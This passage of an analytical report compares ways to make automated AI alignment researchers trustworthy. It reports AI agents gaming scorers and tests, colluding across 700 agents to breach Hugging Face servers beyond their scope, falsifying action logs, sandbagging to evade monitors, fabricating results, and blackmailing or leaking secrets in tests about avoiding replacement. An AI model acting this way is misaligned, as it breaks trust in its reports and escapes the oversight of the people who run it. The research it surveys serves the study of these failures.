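Gaming the score is much better documented. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to do this. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into by the permitted method. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to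 steal the answers. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Agents cheat to raise their scores in alignment research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it made training data that copied the benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but their monitor was built on the same model as the agents and may have missed some cheating.

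OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to training that had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In May, agents in training had used an earlier message board to get help with difficult tasks, some of which were impossible without hacking or other misbehaviour, according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's investigators found that models that had completed a task this way became more likely to use a message board later, and that models increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on.

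That is good evidence for reward errors as a cause, but it comes from the company that made the errors. The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and check whether a developer's fixes would work. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

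Agents that game a task often misreport their work too, since they may need to hide the cheating. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time, according to system cards that Bowkis and colleagues cite. In eight of the 39 cheating cases in Anthropic's experiment, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that approved its code.

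The Hugging Face agents went further and falsified some of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications, which are also a concern for anyone who relies on an agent's logs to check its research.

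An agent can report false results without trying to deceive anyone. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (an agent given part of the job by the main agent) made up or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to check the subagents' work and caught all five. A subagent might invent a number because training rewarded confident answers or because it lost track of what it had done, and the log may look the same in both cases. They also found no sign that the main agents misrepresented their experiments, and these agents dropped their more marketable claims when the results didn't support them.

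The same incident is the clearest example of agents exceeding their authorised scope. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because it would help the other agents and might help them all to cheat.

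OpenAI partly blames the agents' persistence, which it had good reason to encourage. It writes in its technical report (quoted in Reece, 2026) that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them more willing to take orders from one another. Nobody outside the company has tested either explanation.

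In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had described the earlier GPT-6 Astra as better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. This suggests that OpenAI has now used some form of data intervention in a released model, but the description is too general to show how much the data contributed.

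The last failure can happen without bad intentions. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on one after five. Another tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's input data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The agents also stopped following explicit rules as the days passed, and both of their papers exceeded the page limit.

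Lack of skill is the obvious cause, though the study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or couldn't abandon their first approach. More reasoning effort helped somewhat. It isn't clear that better values would have helped at all, since these agents were already candid about their negative results.

Human experts caught those mistakes. The investigators at OpenAI had a harder job when they used GPT-5.6 Sol for safety research on an important question, because it analysed far more text than they could read. In six days, about $400,000 worth of model use produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which three experts could not fully check. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and they made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They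 also couldn't rule out that the model was lying to them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack.

### Why alignment research is hard to check

Developers can test whether training has made a model more capable, but they can't safely test whether a powerful model would betray them by giving it the chance. They have to decide how much indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of internal activations, shows about the model they want to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such decisions hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

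Research in other fields also depends on flawed judgement, but later experiments usually expose the mistakes. In alignment research, the developer may already have deployed a dangerous model by then. Gathering better evidence can also be slow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but they expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days. Studying those could take many long runs, so alignment research may fall behind capability research even if agents are equally good at both.

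Automation also allows errors to pass from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which Agent N helps people to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. If the first assessment is wrong, a misaligned model helps to assess its successor. An honest mistake can also spread, for example if an agent invents a faulty measure of alignment and later agents train models to score well on it.

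Developers have already tried a small version of this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the checkpoint scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but the agent was optimising the model against that audit, so a high score is less reassuring than it would be on a test the agent had not used.

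Even a large body of correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support a model's safety but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 50%, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is fifty times higher. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same parameters and training.

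Human researchers make correlated errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that correlated errors made by AI systems will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a filename that reveals its purpose to the model. And they can produce research much faster than people can read it.

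This is mostly an argument about future systems, and good AI reviewers might weaken it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later found. But they listed the fatal flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both papers under review were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

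### Five tests for a method

No single measure of alignment would cover all of this, so it is fairer to compare data interventions with the other ways of making an automated researcher trustworthy on five questions.

1. Which of the five failures does the method address? A model that would never sabotage an experiment may still misread its results, and a better researcher may be better at gaming its score.

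2. How large is the effect? The right comparison is with a model that had good ordinary training but not the method in question, on situations unlike those the method used. Small failure rates still matter when agents do so much work. At the 2.4% rate that Anthropic's monitor found, a system that runs 10,000 experiments would cheat in about 240.

3. Does the effect survive further training? The most informative test would be long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, including some that the model can pass only by cheating, since that is apparently where OpenAI's agents picked up their habits.

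4. Does it transfer to long research tasks? A model that gives good answers to short dilemmas may behave differently after several days of failed experiments, when it has lost track of its instructions or met other agents that want its help.

5. Can anyone verify that it worked? A good score might mean that the model is trustworthy, that it recognised the test, or that its developers trained it on something similar. Verification needs evidence that neither the developers nor the model optimised for, and preferably someone outside the company who has enough access to check it.

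## How do data interventions compare with character training?

Character training and data interventions both aim to produce a model that behaves well in situations its developers didn't foresee. In character training, which comes later, a developer starts from a written constitution like Claude's (OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec), produces conversations in which an assistant shows the traits the constitution describes, and trains the model on them during post-training. The developer can also turn the constitution into articles and stories for midtraining, so it has to decide whether training on these adds anything when the conversations are already good.

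### From a constitution to a trained assistant

Frontier developers publish few details of their character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete recipe in *Open Character Training* and tried it on three open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The recipe starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The researchers wrote eleven constitutions, for characters including a poetic assistant, an over-apologetic one and a saboteur. The character that matters most for safety, which they call flourishing, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

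A larger model then answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the in-character answer, y⁺, over its own ordinary answer, y⁻. For a prompt x, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model gives the in-character answer a higher probability than the frozen copy does, or gives the ordinary answer a lower probability than the copy does. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the copy.

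A model can lower the DPO loss without learning much about good answers. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried DPO on Gemini, it made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. They switched to a variant that limits this effect, but concluded that it wasn't worth using instead of plain supervised fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues added a loss term that directly rewards the in-character answer.

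In the last stage, the model writes its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about its character, one of which asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 transcripts. (A biography of the assistant is much like the documents in a data intervention, except that it arrives as an answer in a chat.)

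Training on the self-written data made the character harder to dislodge. The researchers began conversations with an answer from the original model, had the trained model continue them, and used a classifier to predict which character the trained model was playing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.95 with the self-written data and 0.79 without it.

Character training also made different models more alike. The average correlation between three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after they were trained on a constitution for a loving assistant. Training on conversations can evidently override much of the effect of a model's earlier training, at least on its manner. The tests don't show whether it can do the same for an agent's choices, because the models never used tools.

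Maiya and colleagues report that only the saboteur character caused a notable loss of capability. But in their results, the flourishing character also lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 55% to 48%, even though that character is meant to tell hard truths.

OpenAI has since tried a related approach with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including outside the training domains, and found that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. They present their approach partly as an answer to the deception and reward hacking that reinforcement learning can introduce. But resisting pressure in a test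 is easier than resisting months of training that rewards cheating.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The strongest evidence for character training comes from the same Anthropic study that found large benefits from documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the blackmail scenario and the two related ones.

The researchers first generated scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted the temptation to misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then had Claude answer the scenarios under extra instructions, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. Claude was more likely to reason about ethics in the new answers, whereas in the old ones it had often just ignored the temptation. Training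 on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

They then got the same result from 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, which they call difficult advice. In these conversations, the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by violating a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude what to do.

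To make these conversations, the researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a user with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude reviewed and improved the user's message, then answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

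Most of the improvement came from the final rewrite. Without it, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before training. Skipping the step that improves the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable teacher model. The model could already give much better advice when it was shown the constitution and allowed to revise, and training made it give such advice by default.

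The advice data also led to better behaviour on a broader automated assessment than either set of test-like scenarios did, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Anthropic tested its documents on base models with only a little chat training, whereas the advice data improved Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through safety training and needed less improvement. The results therefore don't show that conversations are a hundred times as efficient as documents.

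### What documents add to fine-tuning

Li and colleagues designed model spec midtraining to make character training generalise better when the examples of good behaviour fit several principles. They use documents to explain which principle lies behind the examples.

For their demonstration, they wrote two specs that give different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributes them to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about affordability and another on documents about America, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. According to The Decoder's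 *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to attribute the behaviour to the value, because including both without that link wasn't enough.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, with less consistent results. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations or merely made it more pro-American by themselves. If T measures how strongly a model shows a value, the test is whether

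T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

A positive result means that documents and conversations together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Across twelve combinations of model and value, the result was clearly positive in six, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed the effect for America but not for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and trained each model only once, so some of this inconsistency may be noise.

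The more important test concerned agents. Li and colleagues used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, in which an email agent can leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. They wrote a spec on self-preservation that draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, trained two open models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations without tools. (Both models had already had chat training, so this isn't quite the usual order.)

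For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the conversations alone. These conversations included the assistant's written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its rules before answering. Li and colleagues used only the supervised part of that method. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved. Baines and colleagues produced the re-measured figures by testing the models that Li and colleagues had released.

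| Model | Original model | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reported | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | 67 | 48 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reported | 54 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, re-measured | 51 | 14 | 11 |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5, for which fine-tuning alone did little. Fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the misbehaviour in Qwen3, and the documents added much less there, only 3 points by the re-measured figures.

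Li and colleagues then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same misalignment rate as without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they included it.

These savings leave out the text of the documents. Suppose 2,000 conversations plus the documents do as well as 80,000 conversations alone. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the developer needs a fortieth as many conversations but about half as many tokens (43 million instead of 80 million). Documents are still useful if good conversations are harder to produce than good articles.

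The advantage disappeared in one case. When Qwen3 trained on many conversations with written reasoning, its misalignment rate fell close to zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues point out that the test could not show a difference at rates this low, and that documents might not help much after extensive training in reasoning. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run.

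Documents also gave some protection against bad fine-tuning data. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning conversations with ones that violate the spec. Misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. At 20% bad data, the model with documents was back at the original rate of 67%. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, with misbehaviour rising less as bad data increased. But their curve started at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad data, whereas their main result for the same training was 5%. Baines and colleagues got 6%, which suggests that the flatter curve understates the damage.

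How a developer writes the spec may matter as much as where in training it uses the spec. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with one that also explained them and one that added detailed subrules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding subrules lowered this to 12%, and adding explanations lowered it to 2%. Li and colleagues used each spec for both the documents and the conversations, so a developer that does only character training should probably explain its rules too.

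### The test on Gemini

Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini 3 Flash is the closest thing to a comparison of the two methods on a commercial model by researchers who invented neither. The team trained versions of the model on single-turn advice conversations modelled on Anthropic's, on documents about Gemini's good traits, or on both, then tested each version in four situations unlike the training data.

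In one, Gemini plays a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get Gemini to confirm a delusion. Another gives an agent strong incentives to meet a performance target by violating its constraints. A third uses agentic misalignment scenarios like those of Li and colleagues. In the fourth, an auditing model spends five turns trying to get Gemini to violate one of its traits, and decides before each turn whether to increase the pressure or change its approach.

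Training on conversations improved results on all four tests, by what the team calls mild to significant amounts. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests, and combining documents with conversations often improved them further. Neither kind of data reduced capability once the team had solved the problems that took up many weeks.

A model trained on conversations picks up their style as well as their values. Many of Gemini's training conversations opened by validating the user's feelings, and the trained model did so in 26% of its answers. When the team removed those conversations and retrained, the model still did so in 20%. The team had suspected that this habit encouraged delusions, but removing the conversations made no difference to the results of the delusion test. The team thinks documents partly avoid the style problem because they can describe good conduct without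 showing the model how to format a reply, but it doubts that this advantage outweighs the difficulty of getting midtraining to work.

### Do documents still help when the conversations are good?

A developer that has invested heavily in character training should also invest in documents if documents and conversations are complements, but it can probably skip the documents if they are substitutes. There is evidence for both possibilities.

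Minder and colleagues offer the best evidence that the gain from pretraining documents remains after character training. They gave all their models the same 300,000 post-training conversations, in which an assistant answers in the spirit of a constitution and reflects on its values. That is a lot of character training for a 3-billion-parameter model. Even so, the model that had also seen the assistant's reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the model with ordinary pretraining. This advantage depended on persona binding, so it required both methods here.

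Increasing the proportion of safety conversations from 0 to 60% didn't close the gap. But those conversations were about harmful requests and attempts to trick the model, not dilemmas like the ones in the test, and they mainly improved its resistance to such tricks. A fairer comparison would use something like Anthropic's difficult advice data, which nobody has tested against reflections in pretraining.

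The same study shows how pretraining can supply values that the conversations leave out. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the models questions that called for it. The model with reflections in pretraining still cited the article about a fifth as often as it would have if trained on all the conversations. The model with ordinary pretraining never cited it, since it had never seen the article. However, citing an article is very different from acting on it.

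Fine-tuning that demonstrates only some of what documents taught can also erode the rest. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that demonstrated four of these rules but not four others. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. Perhaps the model learned from the programs that it didn't need the other rules. A developer that teaches honesty and caution through documents and then demonstrates only honesty might similarly make a model less cautious, though coding conventions differ from values.

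The evidence that conversations can substitute for documents comes from cases where the conversations were good enough on their own. In the toy shipping world of Baines and colleagues, models trained on many examples of a charter rule followed it fully with or without documents. Qwen3 trained on many reasoned conversations is another case, and Gemini may be a third.

Anthropic's claim that combining its methods gives further gains doesn't settle this. In its reinforcement learning comparison, every model that had high-quality conversations also had the constitution documents, so the experiment can show that the conversations add to the effect of the documents, but not the reverse.

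Documents probably lose much, but not all, of their value as character training improves. Their remaining value should be mostly in situations that the training conversations don't cover. An automated researcher will meet many of these situations, but the evidence for documents is also least consistent there.

### Cost, speed and access

Both methods are cheap, and the advice data costs almost nothing. Under the assumptions used above for a model with 50 billion active parameters, training on 3 million tokens takes about 40 minutes on one H100 and costs about $1. Writing and rewriting the conversations with an expensive model should cost less than $100, compared with several thousand dollars for a few hundred million tokens of carefully revised documents. Reinforcement learning costs more because it requires generating and scoring the model's answers. Staff time matters more than any of these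 costs.

Character training saves staff time because it gives quicker feedback. A researcher can fine-tune a finished assistant on a new set of conversations and test it the same day. Training on documents takes longer to test because the model then needs post-training. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of their datasets was one of the most important parts of their work, and they used supervised fine-tuning because it let them do this quickly.

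A developer can choose a dataset quickly by fine-tuning an already trained model on it, but should still include the dataset in a full post-training run before release. Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning an already trained Gemini only on synthetic conversations was much more likely to cause strange behaviour than mixing them into its ordinary chat data. The model sometimes got worse at using tools because the conversations contained no tool calls.

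Character training is also open to more people. Maiya and colleagues started from chat models that anyone can download, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models. Outsiders can even train models on stories by fine-tuning them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on conversations in which a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. In some of the stories, helpful characters become harmful after someone insults them. The trained assistant then also became harmful after being insulted in ordinary conversation.

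That result blurs the distinction between the methods, since a story can shape an assistant's character after chat training as well as before it. It also means developers should check the fiction in their post-training data, even if they never intended it to teach values.

### What each method offers a research agent

Character training has slightly better evidence than data interventions on the failures that matter most for automated researchers. Both methods reduce blackmail and sabotage in staged tests. The most relevant result on gaming a score is that character training helped Gemini improve on the test that rewards an agent for violating its constraints. Anthropic's caveat about training environments that encourage cheating applies to both methods. No study has shown that either method improves research judgement, and none has followed an agent through days of work.

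The main theoretical advantage of documents is that their effects should last through later training. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models resist further training and drift back towards the tendencies they learned in pretraining. If so, values learned early should be harder to dislodge. Minder and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models got worse on the constitution and the moral dilemmas, but those with reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead.

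In the same experiment, mixing in safety conversations equal to 5% of the chemistry data restored most of what every model had lost, so a developer can manage without that advantage. A developer can keep repeating character training in this way, or build it into reinforcement learning as OpenAI has done, whereas documents have to take effect before the later training that puts alignment under pressure. Neither approach has been tested against a long run of reinforcement learning that rewards cheating.

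Training on documents is, in one respect, harder to check than training on conversations. Gemini learned to state its values much better from documents, so interviewing the model, already a poor guide to how it behaves, becomes even less useful.

However, training on documents may make it easier to trust a model's written reasoning. Deliberative alignment trains a model on examples of good reasoning, so the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does. On both Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning reduced misbehaviour more than training on conversations with written reasoning. A developer that relies on reading its research agents' reasoning to catch cheating could therefore teach them values without training that reasoning directly, which may matter more to it than the few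 points documents add to a test score.

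## How do data interventions compare with honesty training?

Reading a research agent's reasoning helps catch cheating only if the agent writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. If honesty training works, the developer can instead ask the agent what it did.

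Truthful reports from a research agent would be valuable even if the agent's aims were flawed. If the agent reports that it changed a test, dropped two failed runs and doubts its main conclusion, a supervisor can repeat the work or discount it. Honesty training can therefore succeed even after the agent has cheated, provided that someone asks in time and acts on the answer, whereas data interventions have to prevent the cheating.

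### Training a model to report on itself

The simplest method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 770 short conversations. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) pairs each of 385 school-level factual questions with a correct and an incorrect answer. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The paper fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learns to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

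They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim in its instructions and told it to keep the aim secret. In one task, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors but book only American Airlines flights, however expensive. Afterwards the researchers questioned the model and measured its honesty with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden aims that it admitted. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

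The fine-tuned model still carried out its hidden aims as often as before, and they were no easier for a monitor to spot. It also followed its system prompt less often when a user contradicted it, 61% of the time instead of 72%. To confess in these tests, the model had to disobey an order to keep quiet, so some of its apparent honesty may have been disobedience.

Training on the false answers was essential. When Li, Phuong and Tan included the mistakes in the conversation but trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden aims on any task. An ordinary model already admits such mistakes, so it has little to learn from these examples.

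*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested many techniques in five settings where models lie for different reasons. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to questions that suggest the user is planning harm. In another, the researchers trained the model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. In a third, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 tries to satisfy the invented biases of automated graders, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and hides this.

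The researchers excluded training data that depended on understanding the lies being tested, because a developer who could already label a lie wouldn't need the model's help to find it. They fine-tuned on conversations in which the system prompt encourages deception and the model confesses to this when asked. That raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt asking for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code and web text did clearly worse, so the models hadn't just forgotten how to lie. But the model with the hidden goal was honest only 36% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 10% with prompting alone.

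OpenAI's confessions method, which Joglekar and colleagues described in 2025, adds an honesty score to reinforcement learning. The model first does its task as usual. A fixed instruction then asks it to list the task's explicit and implicit requirements, assess whether its answer met them, and report any uncertainty. The answer y receives the ordinary reward r(y), and a judge model gives the report z a separate honesty score h(z | y) based on its accuracy. A model that admits to cheating therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

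In the most relevant experiment, a model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words it had written on each line. As training went on, the grader missed more and more of the wrong answers, but the share of them that the model confessed to rose to 100%. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so it's unclear how much that training contributed. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after it. The training may mostly have made its reports more thorough, which is useful but different from making a dishonest model honest.

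Another approach gives the model a separate reviewer that has never had a reason to lie. Wang and colleagues tried training an "honest-only" voice into Claude, but it did no better than ordinary honesty training. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success by putting the reviewer in a small set of added parameters, which they switched on only after the main model had answered. They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that exploits invented biases much like those above, denies doing so, and never admitted it by itself. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model that had never learned the biases flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers from their text alone. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once.

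### An agent that reruns its experiment

When Anthropic's automated researchers cheated, they mostly did so by rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score. Suppose a method averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. An agent that runs it 20 times and keeps the best result can expect a score of about 73.7%. The agent reports that the method scored 74%, which is true but misleading, and its supervisor asks how the agent got that number.

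To work here, a data intervention would have had to make the agent stop rerunning the method, or mention the other 19 runs without being asked. The intervention's documents might have described an AI that reports its results fairly, but the agent would still have had to recognise, perhaps after two days of work, that this applied to random variation between runs. The closest evidence is discouraging, since OpenAI's documents had no consistent effect on cheating at impossible coding tasks.

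Self-report fine-tuning would have helped only if the supervisor questioned the agent, and how much it helped would have depended on the question. The agent could honestly say yes if asked whether the report was true, so asking how many runs there were would work better. This case also differs from the experiment on GPT-4.1, in which the model revealed what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had followed them. Nobody told this agent to pick its best run, so it would have to report its own conduct.

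Confessions fit the case best, because a confession has to cover implicit requirements, such as giving a fair estimate of the score. The agent would still have to recognise that requirement and have a record of the earlier runs. The judge would also have needed the full logs during training, because a judge that saw only the final write-up would rate an incomplete confession as highly as a complete one.

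A lie detector might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic researchers point out in later work on lie detection that a detector can only score what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

### When the trainer doesn't know the truth

Trainers can reward honest reports only if they can tell which reports are honest. This is easy for school-level facts and fairly easy for experiments with complete logs. It is much harder for judgements such as whether a result supports the safety of the next model, and these are the cases where developers most need candid answers. Honesty training therefore relies on models generalizing honesty from cases people can check to cases they can't.

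Another experiment on GPT-4.1 shows how this could go wrong. Li, Phuong and Tan collected very difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually giving the same answer, which it presumably believed. They trained one copy to grade its answers by the answer key and another to grade them by its mistaken beliefs. The first copy largely failed to become honest about its hidden aims, while the second gained much of the usual benefit. A judge that disagrees with the model about a research question may therefore teach it to report the judge's view instead of its own, even when the judge is right.

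It's also hard to know whether the models in these tests are lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They surveyed seven families of such models, and most did poorly by this standard. They built 13 replacement models and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. Wang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they can't be sure how much their hidden-goal model knows about its own goal.

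None of these studies tests a model that has developed a serious hidden aim by itself and has a reason to protect it. Li, Phuong and Tan put the aims into the prompt and warn that their results may not carry over to aims learned in training, which a model might not be able to put into words. In one mildly encouraging result, Claude models trained to lie could still often identify their own false statements when asked to judge a transcript. Given a random true statement and a random false one, they gave the false one a higher suspicion score about 82% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that models don't easily learn to lie consistently across contexts, but they made little effort to build a model that would.

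Other rewards can also work against honesty. Suppose a task gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I'm not sure". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing, so admitting doubt never scores higher. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores higher on average only when p > c/(1 + c), or above 50% when c = 1. A developer could add such a penalty, or score the report separately, as OpenAI does. But a research paper is itself what a reviewer scores, and reviewers tend to like clean results.

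Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models whose developer's other training rewards falsehood. The models often say false things about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, suggesting that they know the facts. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector made the model more honest if the detector caught most lies, training used answers from another source, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Under other conditions, the model could learn to evade the detector.

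### Honesty in production models

Anthropic probably uses some honesty training in its products, since Wang and colleagues write that their best method "resembles practices already used at Anthropic". It isn't clear whether OpenAI trains its released models to confess.

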